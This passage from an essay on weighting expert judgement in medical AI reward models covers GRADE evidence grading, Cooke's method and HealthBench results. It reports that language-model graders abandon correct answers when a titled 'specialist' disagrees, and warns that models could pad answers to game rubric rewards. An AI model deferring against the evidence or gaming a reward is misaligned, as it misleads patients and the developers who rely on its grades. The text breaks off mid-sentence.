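Specialist training may help more. Joann Elmore and colleagues found in 2009 that extra training in breast imaging was the only radiologist characteristic linked to better overall accuracy, although radiologists with this training also raised more false alarms. HealthBench's data showed no benefit from matching doctors to their own specialty, but this was a weak test.

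A large caseload isn't always a sign of skill. Miyawaki, Mafi and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Characteristics and Low-Value Care Provision in Japan*, counted ten kinds of care that usually do little good, such as antibiotics for colds, among 2.5 million patients of 1,019 doctors. Doctors who saw at least 52 patients a day provided 2.3 more of these services per 100 patients each year than those who saw 30 or fewer. They may have been too rushed to examine patients properly, or the fees may have encouraged them to see more patients and do more for each one. The hospitalist and Japanese studies both use the term "volume", but in the Japanese study it measured how fast the doctors worked.

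In Japan, too, older doctors provided more of these services. Compared with doctors under 40, those in their forties provided 2.0 more per 100 patients, and those aged 60 or over provided 2.1 more. This jump at 40, with almost no change afterwards, suggests a difference between generations. Miyawaki and colleagues note that Japan began teaching evidence-based medicine around 2000 and introduced compulsory postgraduate training in 2004. Giving more weight to older Japanese doctors would therefore mean giving more weight to how doctors were trained before these reforms.

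### Reputation and tested knowledge

A developer who asks doctors whose judgement they trust most may not find the most accurate ones. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts in fields such as ecology, biosecurity and medicine to rate themselves and each other, then to answer factual questions whose answers the researchers could check. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, and gave higher ratings to colleagues with better qualifications and more experience, but the ratings were a poor guide to who answered accurately.

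Everyone in the study already had some expertise, so the result doesn't show that expertise is useless. Among people qualified to join a panel, standing does little to predict who will give the most accurate estimates. A respected doctor might still be better at other things, such as noticing that a patient's message leaves out something important.

Exams may be a better guide to judgement than colleagues' opinions. *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), by the American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists in that field, describes a study of nearly 7,000 newly trained hospitalists and half a million hospital stays. Doctors with higher exam scores had better patient outcomes, but doctors' evaluations from their hospital training were not linked to outcomes.

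Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, compared the US medical licensing exam scores of 1,744 Pennsylvania doctors with the outcomes of their 150,907 patients. Patients whose doctor scored one standard deviation higher had 6% lower odds of dying in hospital. Because 2.7% of patients died, that is about one or two fewer deaths per 1,000. Both studies came from organisations that run the exams and have an interest in showing that the scores matter.

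### Cooke's method

A developer can test experts on questions similar to those they will judge, instead of relying on a general exam. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a form of performance weighting that does this for numerical estimates. The experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the organiser knows but they don't. For the chest-pain panel, one might be how many of 1,000 patients with new tightness on exertion had a heart attack within a month, according to a particular registry.

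For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low estimate with a 5% chance that the truth is lower, a middle estimate with a 50% chance, and a high estimate with a 95% chance. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions the truth should fall below the low estimate about once, between the low and middle estimates nine times, between the middle and high estimates nine times, and above the high estimate once. Cooke scores calibration by asking how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to miss this pattern by at least as much:

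$$C = P\!\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $s_i$ is the share of true answers that fell in the $i$-th of the four intervals, and $p_i$ is the share that should have fallen there (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). The term $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which is a standard way to judge how large deviations due to chance tend to be.

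Experts could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative they are. The information score is zero for an expert who treats every plausible value as equally likely, and rises as the ranges get narrower. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The example below uses a cutoff of 0.05 and invented information scores.

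| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Ahmed | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Dr Baker | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 25% |
| Dr Costa | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 | 2.5 | 0% |

Costa gives the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting, but the true value fell outside those ranges 12 times in 20, when it should have done so about twice.

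In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies that had used the method. They set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on Cooke's own score, which combines calibration and information. Its estimates were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting, but less well calibrated. Whether it is better therefore depends on how much precision matters relative to calibration.

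The weights also depend a good deal on luck. Even a perfectly calibrated expert has roughly a one-in-ten chance of scoring as low as Baker on calibration, so Ahmed and Baker could be equally good. The method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the real ones, which is doubtful if the seeds are about heart attack statistics and the real task is to judge a worried patient's message. Seed questions also can't test value judgements, which have no known answers.

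Cooke's method needs numerical estimates, so it doesn't apply directly to votes between two answers. A developer could adapt it by including some comparisons based on patients with known outcomes and weighting each doctor by how often they chose the answer that proved right.

### Language models and the word "expert"

Developers who weight by seniority do so openly, but a model can also defer to experts without anyone choosing that. Developers now use language models to grade answers, and this can happen when a grading model's input shows that a specialist disagreed with its first verdict.

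Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested how five language models respond to disagreement. Each model answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with a text excerpt meant to settle the answer. The researchers then asked the models to reconsider their answers under three conditions: with no disagreement, after being told that another assistant disagreed, and after being told that the assistant who disagreed specialised in the field. The other assistant gave the opposite answer without any reasons.

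Accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points in all five models after a supposed specialist disagreed with them. GPT-4o-mini changed 16.9% of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed, compared with 10.0% when the disagreement was anonymous.

A model can correct most of its mistakes and still lose accuracy this way. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are correct, $h$ is the share of correct answers that the model changes, and $b$ is the share of wrong answers that it changes, then

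$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,b - a\,h$$

In a later test where the other assistant also gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini started with 91.8% of its answers correct, then changed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its correct ones. Its accuracy fell by almost 20 points ($0.082 \times 0.700 - 0.918 \times 0.277 \approx -0.197$). To avoid a loss in accuracy, it would have had to change wrong answers at about 11 times the rate of correct ones, but it changed them at only 2.5 times the rate.

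These losses came from models deferring to a "specialist" who had a title but no skill. The "specialist" always contradicted the model's first answer, so it was wrong whenever the model was right. If a model is right 90% of the time, the "specialist" is wrong 90% of the time, which is far worse than we would expect from a real specialist. The losses therefore don't show that deferring to real specialists is a mistake.

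Giving the source a specialist's title instead of leaving it anonymous made four of the five models change their answers more often, but its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.4. The prompts for the two conditions also differed slightly in their filler text. In a cleaner comparison, Tang and Lin removed the filler and gave both sources the same argument. The title still raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models, and by an average of 2.0 points across four newer ones.

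The wording mattered too. Adding that the specialist "may be wrong" cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate of changed answers from 7.8% to 1.4%. Three models gave up 76 correct answers, down from 171, when told to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. This instruction helped less when the other assistant gave an argument. A developer who uses a language model as a grader would do better to remove job titles from what the model reads and apply any weights for expertise separately, where other people can check them.

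### When rank can stand in for skill

Rank is most likely to reflect skill when doctors earned it by doing the task in question, still do that task often, and find out when they are wrong. A senior radiologist who reads mammograms every day and later sees the biopsy results meets all three conditions. A department head who seldom sees patients may meet none. It is harder to tell whether rank reflects skill at advising patients by message, even among busy doctors, because they often never hear what happened to the people they told to wait.

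Rank also can't settle disagreements between experts of the same rank. The 11 intensive care doctors in Glasgow were all consultants, and the models trained on their ratings still differed on which patients were well enough to leave.

When senior doctors vote differently from junior ones, cases with known outcomes can help show why. Suppose ten of 100 patients with chest pain are in danger, and the junior doctors would send 30 patients to hospital, including eight of the ten. If the senior doctors would also send 30 but include nine of the ten, they are probably better judges, and their votes deserve more weight. If they would send 45 to include the same nine, they may just be more cautious. Giving their votes more weight would then train the reward model towards more cautious medicine, and the developer should decide openly whether patients would want that.

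A developer without such cases could recruit doctors who regularly treat the condition and count their votes equally. Equal weighting reduces accuracy little or not at all if the doctors are similarly skilled.

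## Ranking advice by the strength of its evidence

Doctors who regularly treat a condition can still share a mistaken belief about it. In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave drugs such as flecainide to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because the irregular beats were a warning sign of sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. A trial called CAST then compared two of the drugs with a placebo. Over about ten months, 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on the placebo. Before the trial, a vote among cardiologists would probably have favoured the drugs, whether or not senior cardiologists' votes counted for more.

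Evidence grading would at least have raised a doubt, because studies had shown that the drugs steadied the heartbeat but not that they saved lives. The best-known grading system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). In 2025 some of its developers published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in seven articles in the medical journal *BMJ*.

### From studies to a level of certainty

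GRADE begins with a question that specifies the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome, which *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) calls PICO. Graders collect the studies that address the question. For each outcome, they rate those studies together in three steps.

1. They choose a starting level. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". Evidence from other studies of treatments starts at "low", because people who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that no adjustment removes.
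2. They look for reasons to lower the rating. There are five: flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias), results that conflict (inconsistency), patients or outcomes that differ from those in the question (indirectness), too wide a range of plausible effects (imprecision), and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished (publication bias).
3. They look for reasons to raise it. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, allow this for well-conducted non-randomised studies that found a large effect, or an effect that grows with the dose. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists a third reason, which applies when any remaining differences between the patients would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

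The result is one of four levels, each with its own wording for patients and doctors.

| Certainty | What it means | Wording for a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is almost certainly close to the estimate | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different | It likely has an important benefit |
| Low | It may be substantially different | It may have an important benefit |
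| Very low | It is probably substantially different | We are very uncertain whether it has a benefit |

*Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, a protocol for writing nutrition guidelines, acknowledges that certainty is a continuum and that dividing it into four levels is somewhat arbitrary.

Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, illustrate the rating by asking whether patients who caught pneumonia outside hospital should take corticosteroids, which calm inflammation. The outcome is death, and the evidence starts with a rating of high because it comes from a review that pooled randomised trials. With steroids, 29 fewer patients in every 1,000 died (95% confidence interval 52 fewer to 6 fewer). Steroids therefore seem to prevent one death for every 34 patients treated, though the true figure could plausibly be between one in 19 and one in 167.

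Whether this range is too wide depends on what the graders want to know. If there is no other reason to lower the rating, these are the possibilities.

| Question | Is the whole interval past the threshold? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Do steroids prevent any deaths? | Yes | High |
| Do they prevent at least 5 deaths per 1,000? | Yes | High |
| Do they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000? | No, because the true figure could be 6 | Moderate |

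Every row uses the same trials and results. The thresholds of 5 and 10 are two possible values for the "minimal important difference", the smallest change that patients would consider important. Guyatt and colleagues say that the choice should reflect the values of patients or the public, so a value judgement can affect the certainty rating before anyone makes a recommendation. Graders can mostly avoid this by using zero as the threshold, but then they learn only whether the treatment does some good, which may be too little to matter.

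A wide confidence interval can lower the rating of the evidence's certainty by two levels. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the estimated effect of the lower dose was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. Since the true effect could be an important benefit or harm, the certainty falls from high to low.

The pneumonia example also shows why indirectness matters for an AI system's answers. The 2017 Cochrane review behind the figures found a clear reduction in deaths among patients with severe pneumonia, but not among patients with milder cases. Someone well enough to type a question at home probably has a milder case, so graders might lower the evidence rating again for that person.

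### From certainty to a recommendation

GRADE treats the recommendation as a separate decision. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) advises a strong recommendation when a treatment's desirable consequences clearly outweigh its undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is closer. The panel considers benefits, harms, burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and what patients value. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness matter most when the panel is deciding for a whole population.

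In the pneumonia case, the panel would have to weigh the prevented deaths against side effects such as raised blood sugar. Most people would accept temporary high blood sugar to avoid a 3% risk of death, so a strong recommendation for steroids would be reasonable in severe cases. In milder cases, where the benefit is uncertain, the panel would probably make a conditional recommendation or advise against steroids.

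High certainty doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation. If a cancer drug is certain to prolong life and cause severe side effects, patients will reasonably make different choices about taking it. Low certainty normally leads to a conditional recommendation, but GRADE recognises five exceptions, including life-threatening situations in which a treatment may save lives. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page from a platform for writing guidelines, describes the exceptions as cases where the panel would have little to regret if later studies proved it wrong. Advice to call an ambulance for crushing chest pain could qualify, since nobody would test it by telling half the patients in a trial to stay at home.

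For a reward model, the strength of a recommendation matters as much as the certainty of the evidence behind it. According to *Interpretation of GRADE Recommendations*, most patients would want to follow a strong recommendation, so health services can use adherence to it as a measure of quality. A developer could likewise turn a strong recommendation into a rubric criterion. When a recommendation is conditional, different choices suit different patients, so the criterion should reward an answer for explaining the choice. Under the American family physicians' blood pressure guideline, for example, a good answer would state the strongly recommended target of 140/90 and offer the weakly recommended target of 135/85 as an option. An answer that insisted on the lower target would lose points.

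GRADE would do little to settle the seven-to-three vote on the patient with a tight chest. Coussens and Ly's study of emergency admissions wasn't a randomised trial, so its evidence starts with a rating of low. The evidence is also indirect, because the study's patients had already come to an emergency department and the vote is about whether to go to one. That could lower the rating to very low. A panel could then make a conditional recommendation or decide that the danger justifies a strong one, and doctors who disagreed in the vote would probably disagree about which to choose.

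### Whether graders agree

Reem Mustafa and colleagues tested GRADE's consistency in 2013. They asked 15 members of the GRADE working group and 10 graduate students to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. The reliability for two raters was about 0.3 when they used general impressions. With GRADE, it was 0.72 for the working group and 0.66 for the students.

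Reliability rose to between 0.74 and 0.80 with three raters and to about 0.8 with four. The formula for averaging several raters predicts this rise, which implies that the figures for two raters describe the average of a pair. The same formula gives a single rater using GRADE a reliability of only about 0.5 to 0.56. GRADE clearly improves on unaided judgement, but a developer should have at least two people grade each claim. All the raters in this study had completed training exercises, so untrained doctors could do worse.

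Part of the remaining disagreement comes from judging the flaws in individual studies. Guyatt and colleagues report that reviewers often disagree when they use RoB 2, a standard tool for assessing bias in trials. Reviewers also differ on how many flaws make a study unreliable. One team reviewing trials of drugs to prevent stomach bleeding considered a single serious flaw enough. A team reviewing studies of red meat required two, and a team reviewing studies of antipsychotic drugs and fractures required three. Experiments can't easily show which number is right, because nobody knows how often a design flaw distorts a study's result.

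Even when a guideline gives doctors a rule based on the evidence, they apply it differently. The European Society of Cardiology sorts people into three categories of cardiovascular risk. For most people, a doctor calculates the ten-year risk with the SCORE2 formula and compares the result with cutoffs for the patient's age. Doctors don't use the formula for people with certain conditions, such as diabetes.

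In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Santos, Duarte and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to sort 30 invented patients into these categories. They compared the results with categories agreed by three senior cardiologists, who had initially disagreed on three patients. The clinicians' kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and the kappa for all their ratings together was 0.52. These kappas are weighted so that confusing the lowest category with the highest counts for more than a near miss. Thirty cases give only a rough kappa for each clinician, but a range this wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Surveys suggest that fewer than half of clinicians regularly use risk calculators, which may explain part of the variation.

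Santos and colleagues also tested 11 language models, the best of which reached a kappa of 0.69. The models found nearly all the relevant facts in the patients' notes but often made mistakes in the calculation. When the researchers entered what the models had found into a spreadsheet that calculated SCORE2, the kappas rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for the 20 patients to whom the formula applied. If a guideline's rule is a calculation, a developer can therefore get a better reference answer from a spreadsheet than from a panel of doctors.

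### How much advice has strong evidence

Cardiology has more large trials than most fields, yet most of its recommendations aren't based on them. In 2019 Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues reviewed the evidence behind the then-current American and European heart guidelines. Only 8.5% of the 2,930 American recommendations and 14.2% of the 3,399 European ones had the top level of evidence, meaning more than one randomised trial or a pooled analysis of trials. Expert opinion or limited data supported 41.5% of the American recommendations and 54.8% of the European ones. The share with top-level evidence had not grown over the previous decade.

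Cancer guidelines were similar in 2011, when Thejaswi Poonacha and Ronald Go examined those of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. Only 6% of the recommendations had both high-level evidence and uniform agreement among the experts. For the great majority, the experts agreed but the evidence was weaker. A developer who follows guidelines is therefore often following a panel's majority opinion, although the panel has at least read the research.

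Strong recommendations can rest on weak evidence. Paul Alexander and colleagues reviewed the World Health Organization's guidelines from 2007 to 2012 and reported in 2014 that 289 of 456 recommendations were strong. Of those, 160 (55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Researchers have found rates of such mismatches from 12% to 50% in other bodies' guidelines.

A follow-up study, *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, found that these recommendations were often inconsistent with GRADE's guidance, although some could fall under its five exceptions. For *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016), researchers interviewed panel members about their reasons. Some worried that governments would ignore a conditional recommendation, and politics also played a part. A reward model that favoured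 answers matching strong recommendations would reproduce those choices, so its developer also needs to record the certainty of the evidence.

### Practices that trials later reversed

Flecainide is one of many such cases. In 2019 Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and found 396 medical reversals, which are established practices that turn out to be no better than a simpler or older alternative, or worse than it.

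That total doesn't show what share of medicine is wrong. A 2013 study by Vinay Prasad and colleagues gives a better estimate. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 confirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive. But researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, so the share of untested practices that would be reversed is probably lower.

If evidence grades are useful, recommendations with better evidence should last longer. Mark Neuman and colleagues tested this in 2014 by checking whether 619 strong recommendations in American heart guidelines were kept in the next edition. Panels kept 90.5% of those backed by several randomised trials, 81.0% of those backed by one trial or by observational studies, and 73.7% of those backed by opinion or customary practice.

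This is good evidence that grades carry information, but the same organisations wrote both editions, and a panel may be reluctant to drop advice it once supported with trials, whatever the newer research shows. The differences are also moderate. Nearly three-quarters of the recommendations based on opinion survived, so a reward model that treated them all as worthless would discard a lot of advice that doctors still consider sound.

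### Tying rewards to guidelines

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) propose using evidence grades to train AI systems. They criticise HealthBench for judging answers by doctors' opinions rather than the best clinical evidence. This could build the habits of particular doctors and regions into AI systems, with the worst effects in poorer countries, whose diseases and guidelines get little coverage.

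Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each rubric criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more points for criteria with better evidence. They would allow exceptions when a patient's circumstances make the guideline unsuitable, and would use patients' later outcomes to adjust the rewards. They haven't yet trained a model this way.

Other researchers have built parts of such a system, but to test AI models rather than to provide rewards. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that writes rubrics by imitating a GRADE review. Starting from the NCCN's guideline on the most common type of lung cancer, the agent turns each clinical question into PICO form, searches the guideline and related research, writes a full answer, and extracts criteria from that answer. The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. The automated process agreed with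 clinicians' judgements 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

The AI models in the test did worse on questions where the evidence was sparse or conflicting. GPT-5 scored 0.45 out of 1 on these, compared with 0.72 on factual questions and 0.68 on decisions that the guideline covers directly. The other models scored below 0.35 on the same sparse or conflicting questions. There were only seven of them, so the exact scores mean little. Chen and colleagues also left out any case that the evidence didn't support at least partly, which removed the questions that would be hardest for a reward based on evidence.

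In GAPS, a criterion's category depends on whether a good answer must, should or could include it, not on its GRADE level. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* also separates importance from certainty. The benchmark links every criterion that states a medical claim to a passage in a particular version of a guideline, consensus statement or textbook, from a collection of about 40,000 documents. Physicians weighted each criterion by its clinical importance and the harm an error could do. A separate field records the certainty of the evidence, and the criteria's wording reflects it, with different phrases for a finding that suggests a disease and one that proves it.

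All ten AI models in this test answered at least 97% of questions about guideline content correctly. They earned between 29% and 66% of the points when they had to apply guidelines to short cases, and between 18% and 45% when they worked with real laboratory reports. The models usually spotted the abnormal results but earned only 16.5% of the points for matching them to evidence. The problem is smaller than that score suggests, because the criteria for those points required an answer to name its source, often a Chinese guideline, and the prompts didn't ask for sources.

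Neither test shows whether training on such criteria would produce better medical advice. A developer would also need to watch answer length. In the evidence-traceable benchmark's own tests, two models asked for more detail scored about 0.058 higher for every extra 1,000 characters. If the same rubric were used as a reward, a model could learn to write longer answers to meet more criteria.

### Asking a language model for the grade

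It would be cheaper to have a language model grade the evidence itself. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters on 20,611 medical claims, each with one of four evidence levels. When prompted to state the level, the models did no better than chance.

Tayebi Arasteh then trained a simple statistical model to predict the level from each language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a claim. The median score was 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the signal came from the claims' wording, and a predictor trained on some topics or grading systems didn't work on others, so the result doesn't show that the language models had a hidden understanding of evidence. The predictor could still pick out weakly supported claims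 for a person to check, with a score of 0.69.

Many of the "correct" grades are questionable, so the failure to state them is less damning than it looks. About 96% of the claims came from an automated database of single trials. Their grades depended on how each trial's bias score ranked against the others in the collection, which nobody could work out from a one-sentence claim.

Of the 513 claims graded "high", 396 described practices now considered wrong, nearly all of them from the list of medical reversals. Tayebi Arasteh gave these claims the grade they appeared to deserve before the reversal. But some of the practices may never have had high-certainty evidence, even when they were established, and a language model that recognised a discredited treatment and called its support weak would have lost marks. Until someone repeats the test with grades from real GRADE reviews and stronger models,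 a developer would be safer copying the grade from the source than asking a model for it.

### How many points a grade is worth

GRADE ranks evidence by certainty but doesn't set how much more a high-certainty claim is worth than a low-certainty one. A reward is a number, so the developer has to choose these weights. Suppose answer A meets one criterion backed by high-certainty evidence, while answer B meets two, one backed by moderate-certainty evidence and the other by low-certainty evidence. The developer's weights determine which answer gets the higher reward.

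| Points for high, moderate, low, very low | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | B |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 | A |

Both scales respect GRADE's order, but they reward opposite answers. If each level is worth $r$ times the one below it, A wins when

$$r^3 > r^2 + r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r > \frac{1+\sqrt{5}}{2} \approx 1.62$$

GRADE doesn't specify whether $r$ should be 1.5 or 2. Even doubling the points at each level doesn't guarantee that strong evidence outweighs weak evidence, since five low-certainty criteria would together score 10, more than one high-certainty criterion.

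One way to give the points a meaning is to base them on the chance that each criterion is right. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 95% for high certainty, 80% for moderate and 60% for low. Answer B then contains 1.4 correct pieces of advice on average, against 0.95 for answer A. But if a wrong piece of advice does as much harm as a right one does good, each criterion is worth its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong. A then scores higher, with 0.90 against $0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80$ for B. The right number of points for a criterion therefore depends on how much harm it would do if it were wrong, which varies from one piece of advice to another.

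The importance of the advice also matters. Suppose a developer multiplies each criterion's importance by its points for certainty, and the evidence for the first criterion below has low certainty.

| Criterion | Importance | Certainty | Score with 4, 3, 2, 1 | Score with 8, 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists symptoms that call for an ambulance | 8 | Low | 16 | 16 |
| Mentions that statins prevent heart attacks | 2 | High | 8 | 16 |

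On the second scale, a well-proven fact that hardly helps someone with chest tightness scores as high as a warning that could save their life. A model trained on such scores could learn to fill its answers with facts from large trials.

The evidence-traceable benchmark suggests a better use for the grades. A developer can set the points by importance alone and use the grades to check that each claim's wording matches its certainty. When the evidence is weak, an answer would earn full credit for saying that a treatment "may" help and none for saying that it does. Patients would learn how well supported the advice is, and the developer wouldn't need to decide how many weak claims equal a strong one.

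### Where grading falls short

Many medical questions have no randomised trials behind them, but some don't need any. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 were in hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a torn bowel. These events hardly ever happen to people who haven't had the procedure, so the study gives high-certainty evidence of harm without a comparison group. On other questions, such as when to see a doctor about a new symptom, there may be very little research of any kind. Advice on these gets a low grade because nobody has studied the question well, not because the advice is wrong. A reward that penalises low-grade advice will therefore favour answers that avoid the question.

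Guidelines can also rest on studies of people unlike the patient asking. GRADE treats this as indirectness (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 5*). But graders rate the evidence for a typical patient in the question's population, while a reward model has to score advice to one person, who may have a condition that the trials excluded. SPRINT, for example, excluded people with diabetes. The physicians behind the evidence-traceable benchmark checked whether each source fitted the case in its population, medical history, test method and country, among other things. These checks make the criteria more reliable but take far more work than citing a guideline.

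Guidelines also go out of date. Linking each criterion to a guideline version, as Mutisya and colleagues propose, would let a developer find the criteria that a new edition affects. The evidence-traceable benchmark was designed with this in mind but hasn't yet been tested through a revision. The developer would also have to retrain any model that had already learned the old advice. A new version doesn't always reflect new evidence, as the American childhood vaccine schedule of January 2026 showed, so when a recommendation changes, someone should check whether the evidence changed too.

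AI systems might eventually help to keep guidelines current. *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared reference documents about tumours written by 17 AI systems with 50 from the World Health Organization. The best system scored 0.631 out of 1. Even in the experts' documents, only 43% of the individual claims had a citation. The documents explain how to identify and classify tumours and don't grade treatments, so the test provides little evidence of whether AI systems could carry out a GRADE review.

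Finally, evidence grades apply to an answer's medical claims but not to its tone, which can matter too, as one of the three psychiatrists stressed. Researchers could test different wordings in trials, but guidelines seldom specify how warm a message should be or how many warnings it should include. A developer could use graded evidence to check an answer's claims, then use doctors' and patients' votes to choose between the answers that pass. The patient with the tight chest would then get accurate information about the danger, but the votes would still determine how strongly the answer urges them to go to hospital today.

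## Overseeing AI where no answer can be checked

The cause of the patient's tight chest will eventually become clear. Within months a scan may show a narrowed artery, or the tightness may turn out to be acid reflux. A developer who kept the ten doctors' votes could then see who had judged the danger correctly. But many tasks that people now give to AI systems have no answer that can be checked later. Nobody can find out whether a research plan was the best one available, or whether a gentler reply would have kept a lonely person in treatment.

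In parts of medicine, answers already cannot be checked. Jafari and colleagues point out that the effects of mental health advice develop over months and years, and that no biological test can settle whether an answer was good. They cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

### What each rule loses

A developer who uses majority vote needs to know outcomes to measure how often each doctor is right and how often doctors make the same mistakes. Otherwise, the developer sees only how often the doctors agree, and may mistake shared errors for skill.

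Weighting experts by seniority is harder to justify when no answer can be checked. A surgeon's rank partly reflects how their operations turned out. Where nobody learns the results, people are promoted because colleagues think highly of them, so giving senior experts more weight amounts to counting the opinions of whoever promoted them. Weighting experts by their performance on test questions has a similar problem, because those questions need known answers. A developer can use questions from a neighbouring subject, but must then assume that skill carries over.

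Evidence grading depends on studies, and studies need an outcome to measure. Without a measurable outcome, every claim gets the same bottom grade, so the grades can't rank the answers. The developer then has to rely on expert opinion to choose between them.

A reward model that predicts how experts will split is the least affected when no answer can be checked. If it predicts that 70% of doctors will prefer answer A, the developer can check that against the votes of new doctors, regardless of what happens to the patient. But the prediction is only about doctors' opinions, so it doesn't help the developer decide which side to believe.

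### Models that write better answers than doctors

Medicine also has a related problem, in which experts can still judge an answer but can't write a better one. For HealthBench, OpenAI asked physicians to answer some of the questions themselves and to improve answers that AI models had written. They improved the answers of models from September 2024, but not those from April 2025. By then GPT-4.1 and o3 also outscored physicians who worked alone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the format may have favoured the models.

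*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their own work. A physician in the relevant specialty answered each one, with unlimited time and web access. At least three physicians wrote and revised the grading criteria for each task. GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT built for clinicians, scored 59.0, and the physicians scored 43.7 (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). OpenMFM's slide summary, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), breaks the scores down by type of task.

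| Type of task | Share of the test | ChatGPT for Clinicians | Physicians | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on care | 49% | 51.0 | 42.7 | about 51 |
| Writing and documentation | 27% | 64.1 | 32.1 | 34.6 |
| Medical research | 15% | 67.0 | 56.3 | 58.1 |
| All tasks, including some not listed | 100% | 59.0 | 43.7 | 48.1 |

Writing and documentation made up about a quarter of the tasks but accounted for more than half of the overall gap ($0.27 \times 32 \approx 8.6$ of 15.3 points). On these tasks, GPT-5.4 alone did hardly better than the physicians, and ChatGPT for Clinicians scored about 30 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone. It scored no higher on advice about care, so the writing gain probably came from producing notes in the form the criteria required rather than from better medicine. The physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians tied on difficult cases from ordinary use, which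 excluded deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

The model may have benefited because GPT-5.4 also did the grading, and because the physicians who wrote the criteria had just been talking to ChatGPT about the same case, which could have shaped their idea of a full answer. OpenAI's choice of cases worked against the model, since conversations difficult for its recent models were over-represented by a factor of about 3.5.

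Doctors also prefer the models' answers when they judge them directly. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians answered health questions, again without AI help, and a separate panel compared their answers with those from several models. Across 3,500 responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and found that it missed warning signs or failed to ask for context less often.

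This lead may be limited to written answers. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) tested a system that can see and speak. Primary care physicians scored 93 out of 100 for taking the patient's history, and the AI system scored 80. Physicians scored 87 for spotting warning signs and the system scored 67, and the two tied only on triage.

### What a score means once models pull ahead

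The physicians scored 43.7, so specialists with unlimited time earned less than half of the available points on criteria that other physicians had written. Part of the shortfall must be omission, because several people working in stages will list more items than one person thinks of. The rest may be disagreement about what a good answer should contain. The score measures how closely an answer matches what a small committee wanted, so a model can outscore a physician without giving an answer that is better for the patient.

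The difficulty grows as models improve. Suppose doctors mark yes-or-no questions correctly with probability $q$, and a model answers them correctly with probability $p$. If their mistakes are independent, the model agrees with the doctors' marks with probability

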